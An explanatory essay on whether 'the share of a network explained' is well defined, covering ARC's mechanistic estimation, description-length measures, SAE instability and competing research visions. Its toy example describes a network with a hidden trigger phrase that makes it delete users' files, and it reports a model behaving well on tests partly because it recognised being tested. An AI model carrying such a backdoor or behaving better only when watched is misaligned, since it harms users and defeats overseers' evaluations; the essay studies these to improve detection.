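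ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimates. Suppose an analysis of a network's structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of a hundred random inputs. Sampling gives an estimate of 1. A mechanistic estimate uses 1 for those hundred inputs and 0 for all the others, until someone finds a structural reason for the network to output 1 on other inputs too.

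Random inputs are generally good evidence, but they are of little use for very rare behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent can estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling until a catastrophe occurred would take about 10¹⁸ samples. A measure of this kind could therefore give credit for explaining a hidden behaviour that barely affects the average loss.

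The measure has a loophole because the "explanation" could just be the right number. ARC closes it by requiring one explanation, roughly no longer than the network itself, to help answer many randomly chosen questions about the network. For the 432-weight network, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy, and averaging the squared error over many noisy versions.

So far, the clearest successes are with random networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, start from the known distribution of the inputs. They then use the weights to calculate the mean, variance and more detailed statistics of each layer's activations in turn, without running the network on any input.

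For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this method was over 100 times as efficient as sampling in some cases. It also gave usable estimates of some probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with similar compute. But with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Random networks have learned nothing, so predicting their average output doesn't require finding learned features. Training makes the problem harder because, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, it can make particular high-order relations between activations important, and the current estimator leaves these out. The estimator would need extra information about which relations to follow.

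ARC also ran a public contest with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to find better methods. The networks in the last round, which closed on 17 October 2026, were 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. They also had random weights.

This kind of analysis is still far from possible for large language models. Paul Christiano, who leads ARC, points out in *Returning to ARC* that it's easy to measure how often GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but that nobody can predict this rate by analysing how the model works.

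### Measuring the length of a description

Another approach is to ask how many bits it would take to describe the network in terms a person understands. It builds on a general principle of statistics called minimum description length, which favours the model that gives the shortest total description of the data:

total length = length of the model + length of the data given the model

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, adapt this by treating the network's behaviour as the data and the explanation as the model. They first require the explanation to be faithful, up to a chosen margin of error. A reader should be able to reconstruct what each explained part does from its explanation, which rules out true but empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". Among the explanations that pass, they prefer the one with the lowest compositional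 description length:

length = wiring between the parts + contents of the parts + cost of interpreting the parts

Suppose a network takes 1,000 bits to specify as a single block. Dividing it into two parts that take 300 and 200 bits, plus 50 bits for the wiring, saves 450 bits. A copy of the original network would save nothing. If explaining the two parts to a person takes 500 bits more than explaining the single block, the division makes the explanation worse overall.

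The formula includes interactions because the wiring adds to the explanation's complexity. Gauderis and colleagues also prove that the result is never smaller than the length of the shortest encoding of the explanation, so lowering the result lowers an upper bound on the explanation's complexity.

The weak point is the cost of interpretation, which depends on what the reader already knows. Gauderis and colleagues concentrate on the first two costs, which are easier to compute. They prove that reducing these two also gives a better explanation if the method of counting assigns shorter descriptions to networks that people find easier to interpret. That is a large assumption, and it would have to be tested on people for each method.

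### The choice of language

Every measure in bits also depends on the language of the description. Some networks have much shorter descriptions in a language with a short word for "the second-largest number" than in one without it. Switching between two general-purpose programming languages can change the length of the shortest description by only a limited amount, because a translator of fixed length can convert any program from one to the other. But the translator may be thousands of bits long, so the choice of language hardly matters for a description of a billion bits but makes a total of 40 bits almost arbitrary.

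Surprise accounting has a similar problem, because someone has to decide which observations count as coincidences and how many bits each one adds to the total. Comparing two explanations of the same network under fixed rules is therefore safer than comparing totals for different networks.

A short description can also be useless. The overview of ARC's work gives the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training algorithm and the random numbers used in training are enough to reproduce the network exactly, and they take up far less space than its weights. But someone who had only this description would have to repeat the whole training to get the network, and would then know no more about how it chooses its moves. A good measure would therefore have to count the time it takes to use a description as well as its length.

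### The cost of finding an explanation

None of these measures includes the work of finding the explanation. ARC hopes an algorithm could build one during training, using about as much compute as the training itself. This would roughly double the total compute. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano gives less than even odds that explaining a phenomenon in a network is not much harder than producing it by training.

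Cryptography gives another reason for doubt, besides the slow progress on tiny networks. Most cryptographers believe it's possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could feasibly learn more from its code than from its outputs. A network with weights scrambled this way might have a short explanation that nobody could find. Ordinary training doesn't scramble weights on purpose, but this possibility is one reason ARC wants to record structure as training creates it instead of searching for it afterwards.

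Even a successful search might not produce anything a person could read. ARC expects the explanation of a large network to be a formal object, possibly as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, that an algorithm would use to make estimates. Researchers could then outperform sampling on every question they asked about the network without understanding the reasons for any of the answers.

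## Is "the share of a network explained" a well-defined quantity?

People usually want to know what percentage of a network an explanation covers, but the existing measures can give very different percentages for the same explanation. One of Goodfire's substitutes for a small language model recovers 96 percent of the model's advantage over random guessing but only 8 percent of its training compute.

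People distrust such percentages for different reasons. Some think the share explained is ill-defined and would have no correct value even for someone with unlimited time. Others think it is well-defined but that a high value is unattainable. It may also have a definite value only once someone says what the explanation is for. Only an ill-defined measure is useless, since people can measure progress towards a goal they will never reach.

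### A share of what?

Suppose a tiny network has three neurons in its last hidden layer. Each neuron stands for one thing, so the neurons can serve as features:

- A is at 20 on computer code and at 0 on prose. Half of all texts are code.
- B is at 6 on formal texts and at 0 on informal ones. Half of all texts are formal, whether they are code or prose.
- C is at 10 on the one text in a million that contains a secret phrase, and at 0 on all others.

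On ordinary texts, the network always correctly predicts which of four equally common tokens comes next. Feature A narrows the choice to two tokens, and feature B decides between them. When feature C is active, the network instead outputs a command that deletes the user's files.

Researchers have a perfect explanation of A but none of B or C. The variances of the three neurons are 100, 9 and 0.0001. Someone with no explanation can only guess among four tokens, for a loss of 1.39. Knowing A reduces the loss to 0.69, and the network's own loss is 0. The share explained is then:

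| What is counted | Calculation | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 1 / 3 | 33% |
| Variance | 100 / 109.0001 | 92% |
| Loss on ordinary texts | (1.39 − 0.69) / 1.39 | 50% |
| File deletions predicted | none | 0% |

All four figures are correct. If the researchers explain B next, the variance explained rises to 99.9999 percent and the loss recovered to 100 percent, but they still can't predict any deletion. If they explain C instead, they can predict every deletion, but the other two figures hardly change. Which account covers more of the network depends on what someone wants to do with it.

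A deeper problem with the share of variance is that it can change when the network's output doesn't. Suppose we multiply B's incoming weights by ten and divide its outgoing weights by ten. Because B is a ReLU neuron, it becomes ten times as active, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase, so the network's output is exactly the same on every text. But B's variance is now 900, so an explanation of A alone covers 10 percent of the variance instead of 92. The share of variance explained is therefore ill-defined as a measure of what the network computes.

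The best reply is to use measures that depend on the network's outputs, which this kind of rescaling can't change. These measures still give different values for a partial explanation, but each value is definite once someone has chosen which texts and behaviour matter. They all give the same value for a complete explanation, because a perfect account of A, B and C gets 100 percent on every line of the table.

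Some comparisons don't require choosing among the four measures. Explaining both A and B is at least as good as explaining A alone on every measure. This isn't guaranteed in real networks, where explaining only one of two parts that cancel can make the predictions worse.

### Different dictionaries, different shares

Counting explained features makes sense only if there is a correct list of features to count. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether SAEs find such a list. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same texts in the same order. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights.

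They then paired each feature in one SAE with one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest overall similarity. A feature counted as shared if its read and write directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. Only 42 percent of the features were shared. When the team trained nine SAEs, about 35 percent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, two training runs shared only 30 percent of their features.

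Features that appeared in more of the SAEs tended to have better explanations, but some features that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.865. The feature paired with it in the other SAE fires on characters inside longer words, and its explanation scored 0.56. A good score therefore doesn't show that another training run would find the same feature.

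The size of the dictionary also affects which features an SAE finds. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and made of parts that can't be divided further. Their example is a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might have six features, one for each colour and each shape. A larger one might have nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one feature has to be active at a time instead of two.

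Suppose a researcher understands everything except triangles. That same knowledge covers five of the six features in the small dictionary, or 83 percent, but only six of the nine in the large one, or 67 percent.

To see how real dictionaries differ, Leask and colleagues moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones, mainly using SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. Features unlike any in the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so the smaller SAE had lacked some information. Features similar to existing ones usually increased the error, because the SAE now represented the same information twice.

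The team also trained a second SAE on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". So larger dictionaries combine old features instead of only adding missing ones to a fixed list.

Circuits raise the same problem. A researcher can start from a possible algorithm and look for it in the network, or start from a circuit and work out which algorithm it implements. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) says that neither approach leads to a unique answer. It cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025), which showed that one algorithm can match several circuits and one circuit can match several algorithms.

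For example, a network might report whether exactly one of two statements is true. It could check that at least one is true but not both, or it could check whether only the first is true and whether only the second is true. If the network uses only one of these methods, interventions can often show which. But if it contains a circuit for each, either circuit may reproduce the behaviour perfectly by itself. A researcher who had found only one could then report a faithfulness of 100 percent with half of the relevant parts still unexplained.

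### Can different accounts be the same?

Different lists of units might still describe the same computation. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. Nobody can check every network, so they use samples. They take a network, change only parts outside its circuit for a task, and treat the result as a variant that does the task in the same way. They then check whether the network's activations are more similar to its variant's or to those of a second network. If both networks use the same method, the variant should be closer only about half the time:

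congruity = 1 − |2f − 1|

where f is the share of comparisons in which a network's own variant is closer. If f is 0.5, the congruity is 1. If f is 0.95, it is 0.1.

Sun and Toneva tried this on six handwritten programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. The sorting programs had an average congruity of 0.43 with one another but only 0.01 with the counting programs. On the task with Mary and John, average congruity was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. This agrees with earlier studies that found the two families use different circuits.

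This is a sensible way to avoid counting harmless differences as disagreements, but it doesn't yet give a share explained. It tests whether two networks use the same method without identifying that method, and making the variants requires already knowing which parts lie outside the circuit. Sun and Toneva also found that the definition gives absurd results unless someone first chooses a level of detail.

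Groups of features may be more stable than single ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which the individual features changed from one SAE to another, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Similarly, a map with axes pointing north and east covers the same plane as one with axes pointing north-east and north-west. Researchers could perhaps measure how much of each subspace they understand, but current explanations describe single features, which correspond to the axes.

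A method might also determine the number of units itself, instead of filling a dictionary whose size researchers chose. Goodfire's division of a model's weights may come closer to this than SAEs do, because its count of pieces in use is fairly stable at about 10,000. But a stable count doesn't guarantee stable units. The two SAEs Paulo and Belrose compared had the same number of features but shared fewer than half of them.

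SAEs could also disagree even if a right list of features exists. The artificial activations that Korznikov and colleagues used had a right list, and two SAE designs still missed nearly all of it. Training an SAE can produce many different solutions, and some designs are more consistent than others. Earlier studies of GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries and an older design, found that over 90 percent of features were shared. Leask and colleagues are themselves unsure whether canonical units exist.

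The share of features explained is well-defined only for a particular dictionary. Measures that don't count units, such as loss recovered or the surprise remaining after an explanation, avoid this problem.

### How much detail does an explanation need?

Even with a fixed list of units, someone has to decide how closely the explanation must match the network. As the mathematician Dmitry Vaintrob writes in his essay *Dmitry's Koan*, "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision."

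One could set the precision absurdly low. A table of which word tends to follow the previous two or three accounts for most of the difference in loss between an untrained transformer and an 80-billion-parameter Llama model, but nobody would accept the table as an explanation of Llama.

The precision required of an explanation could also be absurdly high. A network's weights carry traces of errors in the training texts, of which texts happened to be sampled, of the random starting weights, and of the random order in which the texts were processed. Even with perfect training, a network made of ReLUs can only approximate a smooth curve by joining straight pieces, and this also leaves traces in the weights. A complete explanation in the strictest sense would have to cover all of them.

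Explaining only what helps the network perform well would still include too much. If a network that recognises handwritten digits needs 10 percent of its parameters for general rules, it can use the rest to memorise confusing examples. In theory, each spare direction in the weights can store about one example. Every stored example improves performance on the training data, so we would have to explain each one, which would take a very long time and teach us very little.

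Testing on new data excludes most memorised examples, but there is no sharp line between memorising and learning. Vaintrob imagines a quotation from an obscure piece of genre fiction that fans have posted a few dozen times. It may well appear in both the training and test texts, so a circuit that has memorised it would count as useful on new data. Few people explaining a language model would want to spend as much effort on this circuit as on the model's concept of Paris.

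Vaintrob's answer is to state the precision as a loss and to test the explanation on a weaker version of the same model:

1. Choose the loss at which the explanation should hold, such as 3.0 for a model with a final loss of 2.7.
2. Find the version of the model from earlier in training that had a loss of 3.0.
3. Test the explanation on that version.

An explanation that passes Vaintrob's test covers something the model had already learned at that stage of training, but it may not cover later refinements. The "training compute recovered" measure uses a similar scale, but it tests a substitute for the finished model. Vaintrob's test assumes that the model's circuits change gradually. If training replaces one method with another, the earlier version may not contain the circuit the researcher wants to explain. The test also requires earlier versions of the model, which developers often don't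 release.

The koan therefore supports the view that the share explained is defined only relative to a chosen precision, but it doesn't show that the choice has to be arbitrary. ARC's criterion of full understanding, for instance, ties the precision to the amount of optimisation in training.

### Who has to understand it?

A precise enough explanation could still be too long for anyone to understand. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Even an explanation a thousand times smaller than the model would fill a gigabyte, or about 170 million words of plain text. Reading it at 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, would take almost four years.

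A reader develops this objection in a comment on Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Full understanding is out of reach if it means that one person can answer any question about a model without handing the question to another system, because nobody can hold that much detail in their head. Even if the person only has to look up the details that matter for each question, they can't be sure of the answer without showing that nothing elsewhere in the model overturns it, which again requires knowledge of the whole model.

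The person could settle for answers that are probably right. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but now sees practical obstacles in backup heads and in heads that work against the right answer. They also doubt that such a modest goal still counts as ambitious, but they support most of the current research on ambitious interpretability.

These arguments suggest that no one person can fully understand a network, but they don't show that full understanding is ill-defined. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined, and treats it as a conjecture that people can understand the explanations. A large team, or AI systems working for it, could hold more detail than any one person, although the team would have to trust whatever its members or machines had checked.

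Hidden structure also limits how far a purpose can narrow the task. Someone who wants to know how a model usually adds numbers can ignore most of the model. But showing that it will never delete a user's files requires checking that each part is irrelevant before safely ignoring it, so the relevant share may be nearly the whole network.

### Measuring progress without a perfect definition

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, which Gao published in December 2025 as his personal view, contains the best-known defence of the idea that researchers can measure progress towards full understanding without a watertight definition of it. He compares this to AI development, which has progressed very rapidly without an agreed definition of artificial general intelligence. Developers used imperfect benchmarks and replaced them when models became too good at them.

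Gao wants to do the same by running the model on activations simulated from explanations and by checking circuits with causal scrubbing or a better method. He expects researchers to find flaws in these tests and have to improve them.

Gao doesn't see the flaws as the main obstacle today. The strictest measures he and his colleagues can think of give every existing method a score of exactly zero. Researchers can't use such measures to compare methods, so they have to use weaker ones for now and move to stricter ones as their methods improve. Gao sees a problem with incentives, because a result that passes a stricter test can look no more impressive than an older result that passed an easier one. He thinks the field should give more credit for rigour.

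Gao's main example of progress is the task with Mary and John. The circuit that researchers published in 2022 contains more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. OpenAI's weight-sparse models carry out tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The newer circuits also passed a slightly harder test, in which the researchers fixed the rest of the model at its average activations over all kinds of text, not just the task's own texts. Gao concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because OpenAI trained new models to be readable instead of explaining an existing one. Randomly chosen neurons in these models are also much harder to understand than those in the circuits.

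The scores of zero are good evidence that success is far off, but not that the share of a network explained is ill-defined, because a measure without a definite value couldn't give a zero. If a stricter test produces a score above zero next year, something will have improved.

The comparison with benchmarks for AI systems is weaker. A model that scores higher on a mathematics benchmark has at least solved more of the problems, but a higher average explanation score needn't mean that anyone understands more of what a network has learned, because networks with random weights also score well. Gao's defence is therefore much stronger for the tests he proposes, which replace or scramble parts of the model, than for scores that only measure how well a description fits.

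Another comment on the essay suggests that researchers might find a good explanation for every small region of the data but no single explanation for all of it. Neither of his tests rules this out. In that case, each region would count as fully explained, and researchers would have to choose whether to count the whole network as explained too.

### Judging explanations by tasks

Four days before Gao's essay, Neel Nanda and his team at Google DeepMind argued in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* for giving up the percentage altogether. They wrote that interpretability researchers, including those attempting complete reverse-engineering, should demonstrate the value of their work on concrete tasks.

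The argument comes from their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs that recovered more of the loss with the same number of active features. But they didn't know what to conclude from this, because zero error would have been ideal but was unrealistic, and nobody could tell them how small the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given job.

The team learned more by testing SAEs on practical tasks. They had predicted that classifiers built from a few SAE features would work better than other classifiers on unfamiliar kinds of data, but this was mostly false. SAEs also did badly at removing knowledge from a model, though they were good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as a hidden goal. The team then moved most of its effort to other work.

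Their main example of useful but partial understanding comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly 0 percent of the time on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it had become better at recognising when it was being tested. Researchers made a vector for this awareness from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 percent. The researchers understood very little of the model as a whole, and features from SAEs worked no better than the vector.

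Google DeepMind's team thinks networks have some clear structure that explains the most important parts of their behaviour, plus a long tail of messy rules that also matter for performance. Researchers have made little progress on the messy rules, and the team is willing to leave them unexplained, based on its judgement of what is attainable and worth the effort. The team doesn't claim that complete reverse-engineering is meaningless or that anyone should forbid it.

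*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that task scores can crowd out understanding if researchers keep using interpretability tools but count only results on a chosen task. One commenter on the team's essay adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, let alone within ten years. The team had already responded to part of this, arguing that a task can itself test understanding. In one such test, researchers had to find a goal that others had secretly trained into a model. In another, they had to predict which small change to a prompt would stop a model from deceiving.

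Task scores are well defined, and they make the purpose explicit. The team also warns that a score can diverge from the real aim. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to an open admission such as "I should lie now" might pass its test and still miss real deception. Even perfect tasks don't measure how much of the model remains unexplained, and someone worried about a dangerous behaviour that none of the tasks covers needs to know that.

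### Reporting several measures together

A compromise is to keep the general measures but stop trying to combine them into one number. Barez and colleagues propose that researchers judge every method on five dimensions and report all five, including the unflattering ones:

| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the parts have the effects that the method assigns to them? | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
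| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the parts account for? | Loss recovered |
| Stability | Does the result survive a new random seed or a rewording of the input? | Overlap between training runs |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Loss of performance after ablation |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in people's predictions |

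This would make several of the earlier problems visible. An SAE could no longer get a good report for its loss recovered without the reader also learning that another training run shares only 42 percent of its features. Specificity would show whether a supposed circuit for one behaviour is really a part that everything depends on:

specificity = |effect on the target| / (|effect on the target| + sum of |effects on other behaviours|)

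If removing a circuit lowers performance by 3 on the target behaviour and by 0.5 on each of two others, its specificity is 3/4.

The framework also turns the question of who has to understand an explanation into an experiment:

explanation utility = share of correct predictions with the explanation − share without it

If people correctly predict a model's behaviour 60 percent of the time without an explanation and 75 percent with it, the explanation's utility is 0.15. This score depends on who takes part, because an explanation that is clear to an interpretability researcher may mean nothing to a doctor. But because the measurement involves testing particular readers, researchers can report who those readers were.

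You can't always tell from five numbers which of two explanations is better, because one may be more complete and the other more stable, and Barez and colleagues give no weights for combining them. They also admit that their measures aren't the only correct ones, that some cut-offs are arbitrary, and that tests with people are slow and expensive.

Their measure of coverage is the share of prompts on which removing the explained parts has at least a minimum effect, so it can depend heavily on the minimum chosen. If the effects on five prompts are 0.05, 0.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.1, coverage is 80 percent with a minimum of 0.1 but 40 percent with a minimum of 0.5.

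The procedure begins with a choice of the model, the layers and the behaviours to explain, so its results are relative to a purpose. Probably no measure of partial understanding can avoid this. Someone also has to think of the right behaviours. Researchers who chose only ordinary texts for the three-neuron network could get excellent results on all five dimensions without discovering that the network deletes files.
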